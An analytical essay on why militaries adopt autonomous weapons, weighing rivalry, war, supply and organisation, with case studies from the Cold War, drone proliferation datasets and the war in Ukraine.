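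The loss of HMS *Sheffield* came too late to explain the invention of either system. An Argentine aircraft hit the British destroyer with a French-made Exocet missile on 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, and the ship sank six days later. Within months, the Royal Navy had fitted the Phalanx to its new carrier *Illustrious*. Britain had faced the same Soviet missiles as the United States for years without buying the gun, although some frigates carried Sea Wolf, an automatic short-range missile. So although the Phalanx came out of great-power rivalry, Britain hurried to buy it because of a regional war.

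Even when a ship had a gun that could fire by itself, the crew did not always let it. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had one such gun, the Phalanx, but the crew had not set it to automatic mode.

The Harpy fits the rivalry argument least well. Soviet-supplied air defences had shot down many Israeli aircraft in the 1973 war with Egypt and Syria, and in 1982 Israel used drones to help destroy Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon. A small country that expected to face more of these batteries had good reason to build a weapon that hunts radars. Cold War rivalry helps explain why Israel's neighbours had Soviet radars, but Israel wanted the weapon because of its own wars. It sold the Harpy to China in the 1990s, so a great power acquired a weapon that had been developed for a regional conflict.

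The history of similar American weapons is better evidence for rivalry. In the 1980s the United States worked on its own radar-hunting missile, Tacit Rainbow, designed to circle until it detected a signal. The US Navy also had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search the open sea for Soviet ships. The Pentagon cancelled Tacit Rainbow in 1991, and the navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk a few years later. Tacit Rainbow also had technical and cost problems, but the timing is what one would expect if the Soviet threat had been the reason for keeping both weapons.

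The Phalanx and Aegis were built to counter fast missiles arriving in numbers, and the Harpy was built to counter radars. None of these weapons was a response to the other side's autonomy. The Cold War therefore supports the claim that great powers fund autonomy when they expect a fast, crowded war, but it gives much less support to the claim that they automate because they fear a rival will do so first.

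### Is it an arms race?

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expected autonomous weapons to set off an arms race. Scharre replies that competition in military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race, which he takes from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Wallace wrote in 1979 that rivals in an arms race increase their military spending abnormally fast. Spending normally grows about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 per cent and can reach 25. The Anglo-German naval race before the First World War is a standard example.

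Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget of more than $700 billion. American spending on autonomy has grown since, but Scharre estimated in an interview with Rodriguez that AI still made up only about 1 per cent of the defence budget.

These figures show that AI was not driving up total military spending, but they do not show how fast spending on AI itself was growing. AI was too small a part of the budget to affect the total much. If the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research in 2020, its total budget would have risen by less than 1 per cent. Wallace's test works better for battleships, which are expensive enough to noticeably raise a national budget, than for software.

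Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the term in 1978 for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. The others may then respond, leaving everyone no safer or worse off. Such competition could considerably reduce human control without a surge in spending. If one military shortens its reaction time by removing a step that requires human approval, its rival may feel compelled to do the same, and both can make the change through new orders and settings at almost no cost.

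Scharre presents this spiral as a danger and does not claim that it has happened, but some officials talk as if they were in a race. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "speed wins" in military AI and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned systems. In terms of the payoff example, Hegseth gives more weight to the 0 for being left behind than to the loss of control that comes with automating.

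Such haste may not produce weapons sooner. Scharre notes that the American F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to go from initial concept to first operational deployment. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the rush and did not mention a foreign rival. Scharre told Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military is better at putting the technology to use.

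## The case that technology supply and organisation set the pace

If the United States and China are in an adoption competition, as Scharre thinks, a strong reason to want autonomous weapons will not be enough to win it. Many countries have such a reason because of a war or rivalry, yet they get new weapons years apart. Some scholars attribute this difference in timing to when suppliers offer the technology cheaply and how quickly each military can reorganise to use it.

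A military adopts a weapon once it wants the weapon, can get it and can use it, so the last condition to be met determines the date. For example, a hypothetical air force that wants a drone from 2020, can afford it from 2023 and has crews and rules ready in 2026 would adopt it in 2026. If a war scare had made the air force want the drone in 2017, adoption would still come in 2026, but a reform that had the crews and rules ready by 2022 would bring it forward to 2023, when the money arrived.

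By this reasoning, war or rivalry drives adoption only if wanting the weapons is the last condition a military meets, or if the threat also speeds up buying or reorganising. Threats sometimes speed these up, as Ukraine's creation of a separate drone branch suggests. The best evidence that supply and organisation set the pace would therefore come from places where they changed but the threat did not.

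### Money and habits

Michael Horowitz developed this idea as adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary, a state that wants a military innovation needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains or operates. Horowitz calls the first requirement financial intensity, which depends on the price of each unit and on whether the technology also has civilian buyers, who help pay for its development. He calls the second organisational capital and assesses it by how narrowly a military defines its main task, how much it experiments and how old it is.

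According to the Yale Review of International Studies, innovations often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the last states adopt them. In Horowitz's theory, an expensive innovation spreads mainly to rich states, and others look for alternatives such as an alliance with a state that has it. An innovation that requires deep reorganisation reaches fewer militaries even if it is cheap.

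A guidance module for an FPV drone costs little and requires little reorganisation. It consists of a camera, a small processor and terminal-guidance software. Phones and hobby robots use similar parts, so civilian buyers have already helped lower the price. The pilot does nearly the same job as before and mostly has to learn when to hand over to the software.

An uncrewed fighter needs a jet engine, good sensors and years of flight tests, and hardly anyone except an air force would buy one. The air force must also decide who commands it in flight, teach pilots to fight beside it and offer careers to people who supervise aircraft without flying them. Former fighter pilots run many air forces and may not welcome these changes. At hypothetical prices of $200 for a module and $25 million for an aircraft, $50 million would buy 250,000 modules or two aircraft.

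The theory therefore predicts that guidance modules will spread within a few years to almost anyone who flies drones, including poor states and armed groups, while a few rich states slowly adopt uncrewed fighters. RUSI likewise finds that home-made, off-the-shelf and boutique weapons place very different demands on their users.

A cheap upgrade to a drone can still require extensive reorganisation. Software that lets the drone search for its own targets may add almost nothing to the price, but the unit flying it must work out where its own troops can safely stand, who is responsible for mistakes and how to test the software on vehicles it has not encountered before. Terminal guidance should therefore spread faster than autonomous target selection, even where the hardware is identical.

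In a talk to American defence analysts, Horowitz said that the main obstacles to military innovation are more often organisational than financial or technological (NSI, 2020). One is a "trust gap", in which people will not let a machine do human work even when it could. Overconfidence may follow, as when American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A military could thus adopt autonomy late and then rely on it too much.

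Organisational capital is difficult to measure in advance. If analysts call a military flexible because it adopted drones quickly, its flexibility can't explain the speed. Horowitz got around this problem in his study of suicide bombing, which costs a terrorist group little money but requires it to change a great deal, by using a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argue that size would be a better measure. The two measures could rate Ukraine's drone branch differently, because it is young but belongs to a very large military.

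### Skills, data and institutions

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies. In Wang's interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025), Ding says that the countries that led past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies through their entire economies, helped by education and training, and not necessarily those that monopolised the latest inventions. Asia Policy (2025), which gives electricity as an example of such a technology, calls Ding's account of how great powers rise "provocative albeit unsatisfying".

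If Ding's argument applies to weapons, the country with the best target-recognition software could fall behind one with thousands of technicians who can install, repair and update an adequate version. But Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that the argument mainly concerns economic growth and applies less to other ways AI could affect national security.

Armed forces may also spread a technology internally much faster than an economy does, because one headquarters can order everyone to use it. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, give the example of copper plating on ships' hulls. Britain's Navy Board ordered it for its first large warships in 1779, and the whole Royal Navy had it by 1786. Only 3 per cent of merchant ships on the Lloyd's register had it that year, and 18 per cent by 1816. A skills shortage that slows adoption across an economy for decades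 might delay an army by a few years.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay doubts that war suits AI. Commercial AI benefits from plentiful data, repeated tasks and laws that keep conditions stable, while war is rare, confusing and largely lawless. He therefore expects militaries to adopt more formal procedures to make automation work, and to use AI mostly in orderly settings.

Much of Lindsay's article is about what economists call complements, the things that make a new technology useful. Cars could replace horses only once there were roads, petrol stations and repair shops. For an autonomous drone, the complements would include labelled footage, regular software updates and rules about who may launch it. One of Lindsay's examples is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan in the 1980s for an automated shield against Soviet missiles. The project had about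 as strong a reason for automation as any could have, because people could not react fast enough to intercept the missiles, but it remained a research programme.

Ukraine fits Lindsay's description of war less well, because years of similar attacks along a slow-moving front have given engineers data and repetition. A great power preparing for a war over Taiwan has exercises and simulations but no footage of that war. Lindsay's argument therefore counts against rivalry as a driver of adoption more than it does against a long, static war. It would also apply to the first weeks of a new war, before anyone has collected much data.

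### Who bought armed drones, and when

Studies of many countries can compare threat with supply more systematically than a single case can. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones among states and asked whether a state's interests or its capacity better explained what it acquired. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones. States with security threats, including territorial disputes and terrorism, were more likely to seek drones, but technological capacity strongly predicted which states would obtain the most sophisticated ones.

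*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a later study of armed drones alone, examined how security threats, type of government and the desire for status affected whether states pursued and obtained them from 1994 to 2019. Type of government made no significant difference until 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. The study attributes this to China's entry into the export market, which made buying easier mainly for non-democracies. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones, and some may have wanted them more for prestige than for use in war.

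*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* article by the same scholars, gives the figures. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of these bought from China. Nine of the 11 were non-democracies at the time. Over the whole period, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones. The United States exported them to one country, France.

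The United States sold few armed drones partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement that restricts exports of missiles and drones able to carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres. China is not a formal member. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the United States turned down requests for armed drones from Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and all four bought Chinese ones instead. This is the strongest evidence for the supply argument, because the four governments already wanted armed drones and when they got them depended on finding a seller.

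The timing is harder to interpret for the other buyers. The Arab uprisings also began in 2011, and wars in Libya, Syria and Yemen followed, so some non-democracies had new reasons to want armed drones just as China started selling them. The study considers threats such as terrorism, but a ruler's fear of revolt is harder to measure.

Turkey later overtook China in sales of armed drones. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023. From 2018, Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent, although the United States had loosened its reading of the 1987 rules in July 2020. *How Global Demand for Military Drones is Transforming International Security and Geopolitics* (Feldstein, 2023) attributes the exports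 of Turkey, Iran and Israel to low costs, better capabilities and few restrictions. Transfers to Africa rose from about two a year before 2020 to nearly 13 a year afterwards, and many of the new drones were Turkish.

But CNAS attributes Turkey's success to the good publicity its drones received from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, as well as to price and delivery times. Loitering munitions fit the supply argument even less well, because they had existed since the late 1980s but, CNAS finds, attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020.

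A single war can't explain the general rise in drone sales, however. CSIS's *Rising Demand and Proliferating Supply of Military UAS* counts 736 drones and loitering munitions transferred between states in 2001–2010 and 1,734 in 2011–2020, and the war in Nagorno-Karabakh began only in late 2020. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, which covers 2025, attributes much higher production and exports both to current wars and to states refilling or expanding their arsenals.

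Most armed non-state groups are already in some violent conflict, so conflict alone can't explain why some use drones and others do not. Chávez and Swed (2024), in *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, studied 998 such groups from 1995 to 2019. Ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of a drone programme. Iranian sponsorship also mattered, and drug-trafficking groups and those that attacked more intensively were more likely to pursue drones. The importance of ties suggests that access to equipment and know-how matters a lot, although the result for intensive attackers suggests that fighting probably does too. Groups that already want drones may also seek out allies who can help, so their ties may partly result from their interest in drones.

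### Two centuries of new weapons

Hariri and Wingender have assembled a much longer record of when states adopted 29 kinds of weapon between 1816 and 2023, from flintlock muskets to armed drones. The published version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 kinds and adds ballistic missiles.

In the 2025 version, Hariri and Wingender measure how many years each state took to adopt a weapon after its first use anywhere, and identify which circumstances went with a shorter delay. The table shows how many years sooner states adopted a weapon under each circumstance. The first column takes each circumstance separately. The second takes all five together, so that a rich democracy's early adoption, for example, does not count in full toward both wealth and democracy. The third also compares each state only with itself, across different weapons.

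| Circumstance | Separately | All five together | Same state compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's first use | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A neighbour adopted it within those ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Above-median material capabilities | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Above-median income per person | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |

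"Material capabilities" combines population, industry, energy use and military size and spending. In the second column, these capabilities and income go with larger gains than war does, which supports the argument about capacity. In the third column, only war and a neighbour's adoption still matter. Wealth may still be important, because this column compares each state with itself, and few states move from the poorer half of the world to the richer half, which leaves little change in wealth to study. Capacity seems to explain much of why some states usually adopt before others, while threat seems to explain much of why a given state adopts one weapon sooner than another.

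The war result may overstate war's effect on adoption. A state counts as being at war if it fought at any time in the weapon's first ten years, even if it had adopted the weapon before the fighting began. Well-armed states may also be more willing to start wars. Hariri and Wingender find that states that started a war with better weapons than their opponent won 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those that did so with inferior weapons.

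A neighbour's adoption is also an ambiguous measure. It may reflect fear of that neighbour, but allied neighbours may simply buy the same jet from the same factory. Either way, it does not measure great-power rivalry, because most neighbours are not great powers, and the United States and China do not count as neighbours.

Two weapons in the data suggest that war and rivalry can affect adoption differently. Prussia pioneered the breech-loading rifle, which soldiers could reload while lying down, but for years only a few of its allies copied it. Prussia then defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 nearly every state had the rifle. The technology was already available, and the wars showed that it was worth having. France adopted the first recoilless field gun in 1898, in peacetime. Germany, its main rival and home to the arms maker Krupp, followed six years later. It had recently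 bought new guns of an older design, which gave it a reason to wait.

### What drone counts leave out

Most of these figures show who has drones, not how autonomous the drones are. A crew flies the Turkish TB2, one of the best-selling armed drones, by remote control. The long-run data record only whether a state uses a weapon, so one armed drone counts as much as a thousand. Hariri and Wingender also leave armed drones out of the comparison of delays because the drones are still spreading. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* is an exception because it examines the spread of loitering munitions as part of the debate about autonomous weapons.

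The two studies that best isolate supply and networks cover nothing after 2019, so they miss the period when FPV drones and terminal guidance became common in Ukraine. Chávez and Swed (2021), in *The proliferation of drones to violent nonstate actors*, write that existing models of how drones spread overlook civilian technology. A model built around Chinese exports of large armed drones may therefore explain little about a volunteer who orders motors and cameras online.

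The measures of threat do not separate war from rivalry either. A territorial dispute can be a shooting war, an armed standoff or one part of a great-power contest. India's border dispute with China, for instance, led to deadly fighting in 2020 but has mostly been a standoff between two large nuclear powers. A finding that territorial disputes make states seek drones is therefore consistent with either war or rivalry as the driver.

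China's effect on the drone market may also be hard to repeat with autonomy. China could choose its customers, so its entry helped some governments more than others. No single country has as much control over the cameras and processors in a guidance module. Cheap parts can explain why terminal guidance became practical in the 2020s, but if nearly everyone can buy them, they can't explain why one army uses them before another. Organisation and threat would then be the likelier explanations.

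### Does scarcity help?

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), a US Army War College article, compares three ways of buying military AI and argues that a shortage of resources can speed up adoption. Militaries under pressure have to value low prices and quick improvement, while rich ones can afford to keep refining a weapon.

The Western system puts oversight and reliability first, and typically takes five to ten years to move a weapon from concept to deployment. Requirements set at the start often stay in place. Russia tests weapons in combat, accepts more failures and passes users' improvements to the factory within weeks. China, in Ruzic's account, has rich resources and adopts technology quickly. It moves commercial AI into military use through established channels, sets common technical standards and funds the work whether or not there is a war.

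Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system. Charities raise money for particular needs within days, and the government programme Brave1 moves civilian technology to the front within weeks. Developers work close to the units and update their software under fire. These are complements in Lindsay's terms, and Ukraine built them very quickly.

Ruzic compares the cost per target destroyed to show the advantage of cheap weapons. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 loitering munition that destroys one costs $30,000. That advantage would disappear if only one in ten munitions succeeded. The reported hit rate for Russia's Lancet, the article's main example, is 77.7 per cent, but that figure comes from Russia, and a hit does not always destroy the target. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the Reaper's missiles and crew,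 and its value for surveillance.

The Russian case can't show that scarcity caused Russia to adapt quickly, because Russia was under sanctions and at war at the same time. Ruzic gives no example of a military that was short of resources but at peace and still adapted quickly, which would separate the two causes. The Lancet also contained smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia processors. If those parts were essential, the weapon depended on the supply of commercial technology at least as much as on a shortage of it.

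Ruzic concedes that some shortages simply make a military weaker. China is rich but, according to the article, makes the same fast choices, which would make scarcity only one way to arrive at a good organisation. But Ruzic infers the Chinese model from exercises, published doctrine and industrial policy, because outsiders can't see how China's military institutions make decisions. An exercise with a swarm of uncrewed boats shows that the boats exist, but not how long the navy took to adopt them or whether ordinary units can use them.

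Western countries have begun to gain some of Ukraine's speed by working with it. A Ukrainian programme that began in July 2025 invites foreign companies to test their weapons in combat, and a British minister said Britain's drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. Most of this happens outside normal procurement. Ruzic wants the Pentagon to make such arrangements permanent, with agreements to test weapons in allies' wars and payment for results in combat. This would give a military at peace some of the organisation it lacks, but that military would still need another country's war to learn from. Ruzic also thinks other militaries can copy some of Ukraine's methods but not the threat to its survival that makes the whole system work.

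## How much autonomy the war in Ukraine has produced

Ukraine has had nearly everything that might speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons: a threat to its survival, heavy jamming, too few soldiers, cheap commercial parts and people near the front who can use those parts. If war leads to quick adoption anywhere, it should do so there. By December 2026, software was steering many drones through the last stretch of an attack. Drones that choose their own targets had also appeared, but there is less evidence of them, and most of it comes from Ukrainian officials and developers.

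Ukrainians often used the word "autonomous" for anything unmanned, and Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in the first half of 2025. Unmanned weapons aren't always autonomous. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The attack was a milestone for unmanned warfare, but people steered the robots by remote control.

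It therefore helps to separate five functions, which reached the battlefield at different times.

| Function | First reported use in this war | Largest reported numbers | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Ukrainian long-range drones, by 2024 | No reliable count | Common on long flights, new on ground robots |
| Terminal guidance | Russia's Lancet-3, mid to late 2023 | More than 10,000 Hornets in three months of 2026, most with AI guidance | Common on both sides |
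| Target recognition on board | Ukrainian add-on kits, by early 2025 | No separate count | In use, but unreliable |
| Coordination of several drones | Ukrainian test of ten drones, about mid-2024 (unconfirmed) | 30 to 50 Russian drones a day in 2025, in groups of two to six | Experimental |
| Attack without human approval | The same unconfirmed test | An unknown share of 35 Russian drones on 2 December 2026 | Reported on both sides, scale unknown |

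### Finding the way without satellites

A long-range drone has to know where it is long before it has to recognise a target. Jammers can drown out satellite-navigation signals or send false ones, and Ukrainian drones bound for Russia had to cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. According to CSIS, an onboard computer guides them across by comparing camera images with satellite pictures and terrain data that planners loaded before the flight. The route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to take the drone around air defences.

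Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which reportedly accounted for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, did not need software to choose its targets. It could fly parts of its route by itself, but an operator still handled most of the final approach by hand. One operator told CSIS that each mission had a 15-to-20-page plan setting out the target and the flight minute by minute.

Russia began work on similar technology in 2023 and now has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). One of its newest long-range drones is the jet-powered Geran-5, part of a family that Russia developed from the Iranian Shahed. In September, *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) reported that a newer version could steer by images of the terrain below. The report relied on a channel that monitors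 Russian attacks, and Ukrainian officials had not confirmed it.

Ground robots came later because they have to deal with mud, ditches and rubble. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to give them autonomous navigation, but that has changed. Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) reported in November that the manufacturer TENCORE was moving a navigation module for ground robots towards mass production. In December, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) described a Ukrainian brigade using the module on a combat mission. The module drives the robot but does not choose its targets.

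### The last kilometre

Russia was the first to use terminal guidance in this war. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates the first use to mid to late 2023, on the Lancet-3 loitering munition. The software stores an image of the target the operator has picked and keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the target moves. It did not work well at first. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Ukraine's digital minister promised an equivalent that February, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March.

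CSIS describes an attack with the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that Russian troops who capture the drone can't use its targeting software. The pilot then flies towards the target area by watching the camera feed. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot has found a target and locked on, the software flies the final descent. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weak spot in the armour.

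The software only has to fly the drone by itself for a short time. Russian portable jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around something valuable, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds. If the pilot locks on to the target before the drone comes within that radius, the jamming no longer matters much.

Terminal guidance helps much less when the jammers are along the front line, because the link may then fail before the pilot has seen a target. The head of a Ukrainian drone company described this problem in the summer of 2024, according to ISW. Cruise control may carry the drone across the jammed area, but a person or software still has to find the target on the other side.

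Terminal guidance also spread slowly at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or one for every 200 of the roughly 2 million drones it built that year. Russian developers first showed the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with homing software, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. The Lancet-3 brought terminal guidance to the battlefield only after more than a year of war, and the function did not become common on small drones until 2025. This is much faster than the thirteen years between the sinking of the *Eilat* and the first operational Phalanx, but slower than talk of weekly software updates might suggest.

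### What the hit rates imply

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, the average number of drones needed per hit falls from 5–10 to about 1.3–1.4. CSIS gives similar figures, with one or two drones needed per target instead of eight or nine.

Whether this saves money depends on the price of the module. The only price in the CSIS study comes from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a camera, a small computer and software together for about $50 to $100. Other modules may cost more. Kryzhanivska puts the kind of small computer used in some Russian designs at about $100 without a camera, and thermal cameras are expensive. The table assumes a $100 module, the top of The Fourth Law's range, and a $500 drone.

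| | Success rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no module | 10–20% | 5–10 | $2,500–5,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no module | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | $1,000–1,670 |
| Any pilot, $100 module | 70–80% | 1.25–1.43 | $750–860 |

On these figures, the exact price hardly matters for an ordinary pilot. Even if the module succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, it pays for itself at any price below $1,250 for a pilot who would otherwise hit 20 per cent of the time. For a pilot who already hits half the time, it is worth buying only below $200. So guidance is most valuable to an army that keeps losing its best pilots and has to train new ones quickly. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS.

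Terminal guidance saves little labour on each flight, but a pilot who needs 1.4 flights per hit instead of 5 can do the work of three or four pilots. A shortage of people is therefore a reason to adopt terminal guidance as well as software that picks targets.

The estimate comes from CSIS interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several people from different organisations agreed on the figures, which makes them more reliable than one company's claims, but some of those interviewed sell the modules, and nobody published a count of launches and hits. CSIS also says that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, although its own ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. Success here means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the drone will probably hit a tank but may miss the part where a hit would destroy it.

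The module would be worth buying even if its hit rate has been greatly exaggerated. If guided drones hit only 40 per cent of the time, each hit would cost $1,500 at the assumed prices, still well below the $2,500 for an ordinary pilot on a good day. But the module would not be worth buying if the drones crashed in the jammed belt before reaching the target area, because each crash would waste the module as well as the drone.

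### Cable before software

ISW reports that Russia and Ukraine ran into trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. Russian developers had worked on these in parallel with the Lancet's software, probably so that they would not have to wait for it to mature. Armies have steered missiles through wires in a similar way for decades, but these drones were simple enough to make in quantity. From mid-2024 they gave the Ukrainians serious problems, and a year later Ukraine was still trying to catch up with Russian production.

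In May 2025, after almost two years of testing, one Ukrainian manufacturer called the software "raw". It guided fixed-wing drones over longer distances reasonably well, but units struggled to get small quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The drones also had trouble following moving vehicles, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS had given a recognition range of about a kilometre in combat, or twice that in ideal conditions. Better cameras on some systems or optimism among the people CSIS interviewed could explain the difference.

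The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) concluded in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. It expected cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones to remain necessary for months to come. This was a fair description of the front at the time. The first answer to jamming that spread widely was to control drones through a fiber-optic cable, which kept a human pilot in control. This counts against a simple version of the argument that war produces autonomy.

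The cable reaches a few tens of kilometres at most, too short for attacks on supply roads 150 kilometres behind the front or attacks on Kyiv from Russia. In 2026 autonomy advanced fastest on longer flights, as would be expected if the choice between cable and software depends on distance.

### The Hornet and the growth of 2026

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI terminal guidance on short-range FPV drones to 2025. Mid-range drones followed in the spring of 2026. These fixed-wing drones can reach roughly 150 miles behind the contested zone, and they began to hit Russian supply convoys repeatedly. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of mid-range drones a year, compared with millions of FPV drones.

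The best-documented of them is the Hornet, a loitering munition from the American company Perennial Autonomy. The defence publisher Janes reported that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is about 110 Hornets a day. In those three months, Ukraine used as many Hornets as all the AI-enhanced drones it had begun to buy in 2024.

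The figure comes from one unnamed defence source and counts drones used, not targets hit. Russian officials also have an interest in describing the threat, but their account only partly matches this one. A Russian security source told the state news agency TASS that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia flew pre-programmed routes, while operators still controlled some of the drones sent to hit valuable targets. Neither kind of drone has to choose its own target.

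It is also unclear how much control people have over the Hornet. According to a Janes reference work, its optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, which would make it an autonomous weapon if crews used it that way. Axe describes software that takes over when the operator loses contact, which sounds more like terminal guidance. Both descriptions may be accurate for different missions. The number is therefore strong evidence that guidance software is now used routinely, but only weak evidence of how often software picks the target.

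Even so, it makes ISW's finding about scale out of date, little more than a year after publication. The complaint about moving targets is also weaker, since trucks on a supply road are often moving, though videos of successful strikes don't show how many drones missed. A particular design may not stay in mass use for long. Kryzhanivska quotes a Ukrainian officer who thought in December that light mid-range drones, with warheads of up to 5 kilograms, could no longer disrupt supplies on either side. Heavier drones had taken over much of that work.

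Russia has introduced new drone models too. In an October issue of the same newsletter, Kryzhanivska cited Ukrainian reports that Russian forces had begun using a fast reconnaissance drone called Koshchei, with AI functions and obstacle avoidance. ISW had expected the Kremlin's growing control over volunteer developers to slow such work. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article in *The Moscow Times*, Dubow (2026) argues that Russia made progress by concentrating on narrow military uses while falling behind in general AI models. Central control may still have prevented some Russian inventions, but Russia has used AI-equipped drones in battle despite it.

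### Recognising a tank

To choose a target, software must detect an object, classify it, then track it as it moves. A Ukrainian kit called ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, can detect and lock on to targets a kilometre away, according to CSIS. Its categories include tanks, artillery and infantry, but also civilian cars and minivans. A drone with the kit is an autonomous weapon if no pilot confirms the target. ZIR's makers have said they are working towards drones that fly, search and attack by themselves.

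Most of those building such systems say the obstacle is reliability. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published in early 2026, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts agreed that no weapon yet reliably combined navigation, detection, selection and attack. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed things that sharp-eyed pilots noticed, even after training on a lot of footage of Russian tanks. Snow can cause errors in a model trained on few images of it. A model may also miss a target that fills only a few pixels, and a better camera is an added expense that is lost when the drone explodes.

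The enemy can deliberately make targets harder for a drone to recognise. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Russian crews repainted aircraft and put tyres on them, apparently so that the aircraft would no longer match the images in a drone's memory. Repainting a bomber is cheap, but the drone's developers then have to collect new pictures and retrain the model.

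The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company working with Ukraine, was more optimistic and said its model identified Russian vehicles with over 80 per cent certainty. But a certainty score is the software's own estimate. It does not measure how often the software is right, and it leaves out vehicles the software failed to notice.

These doubts were about dependable use on a large scale, and they remain in 2026. A developer who goes by Walrus told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the full capability but did not use it widely, and expected that to change within 18 months.

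### Several drones at once

Drones in a true swarm share information and adjust their plans together, so a hundred drones flying separately to a hundred targets are not a swarm. CSIS found small experiments in Ukraine but no true swarms, and in 2026 Kempkey and colleagues also found no fully autonomous swarms there.

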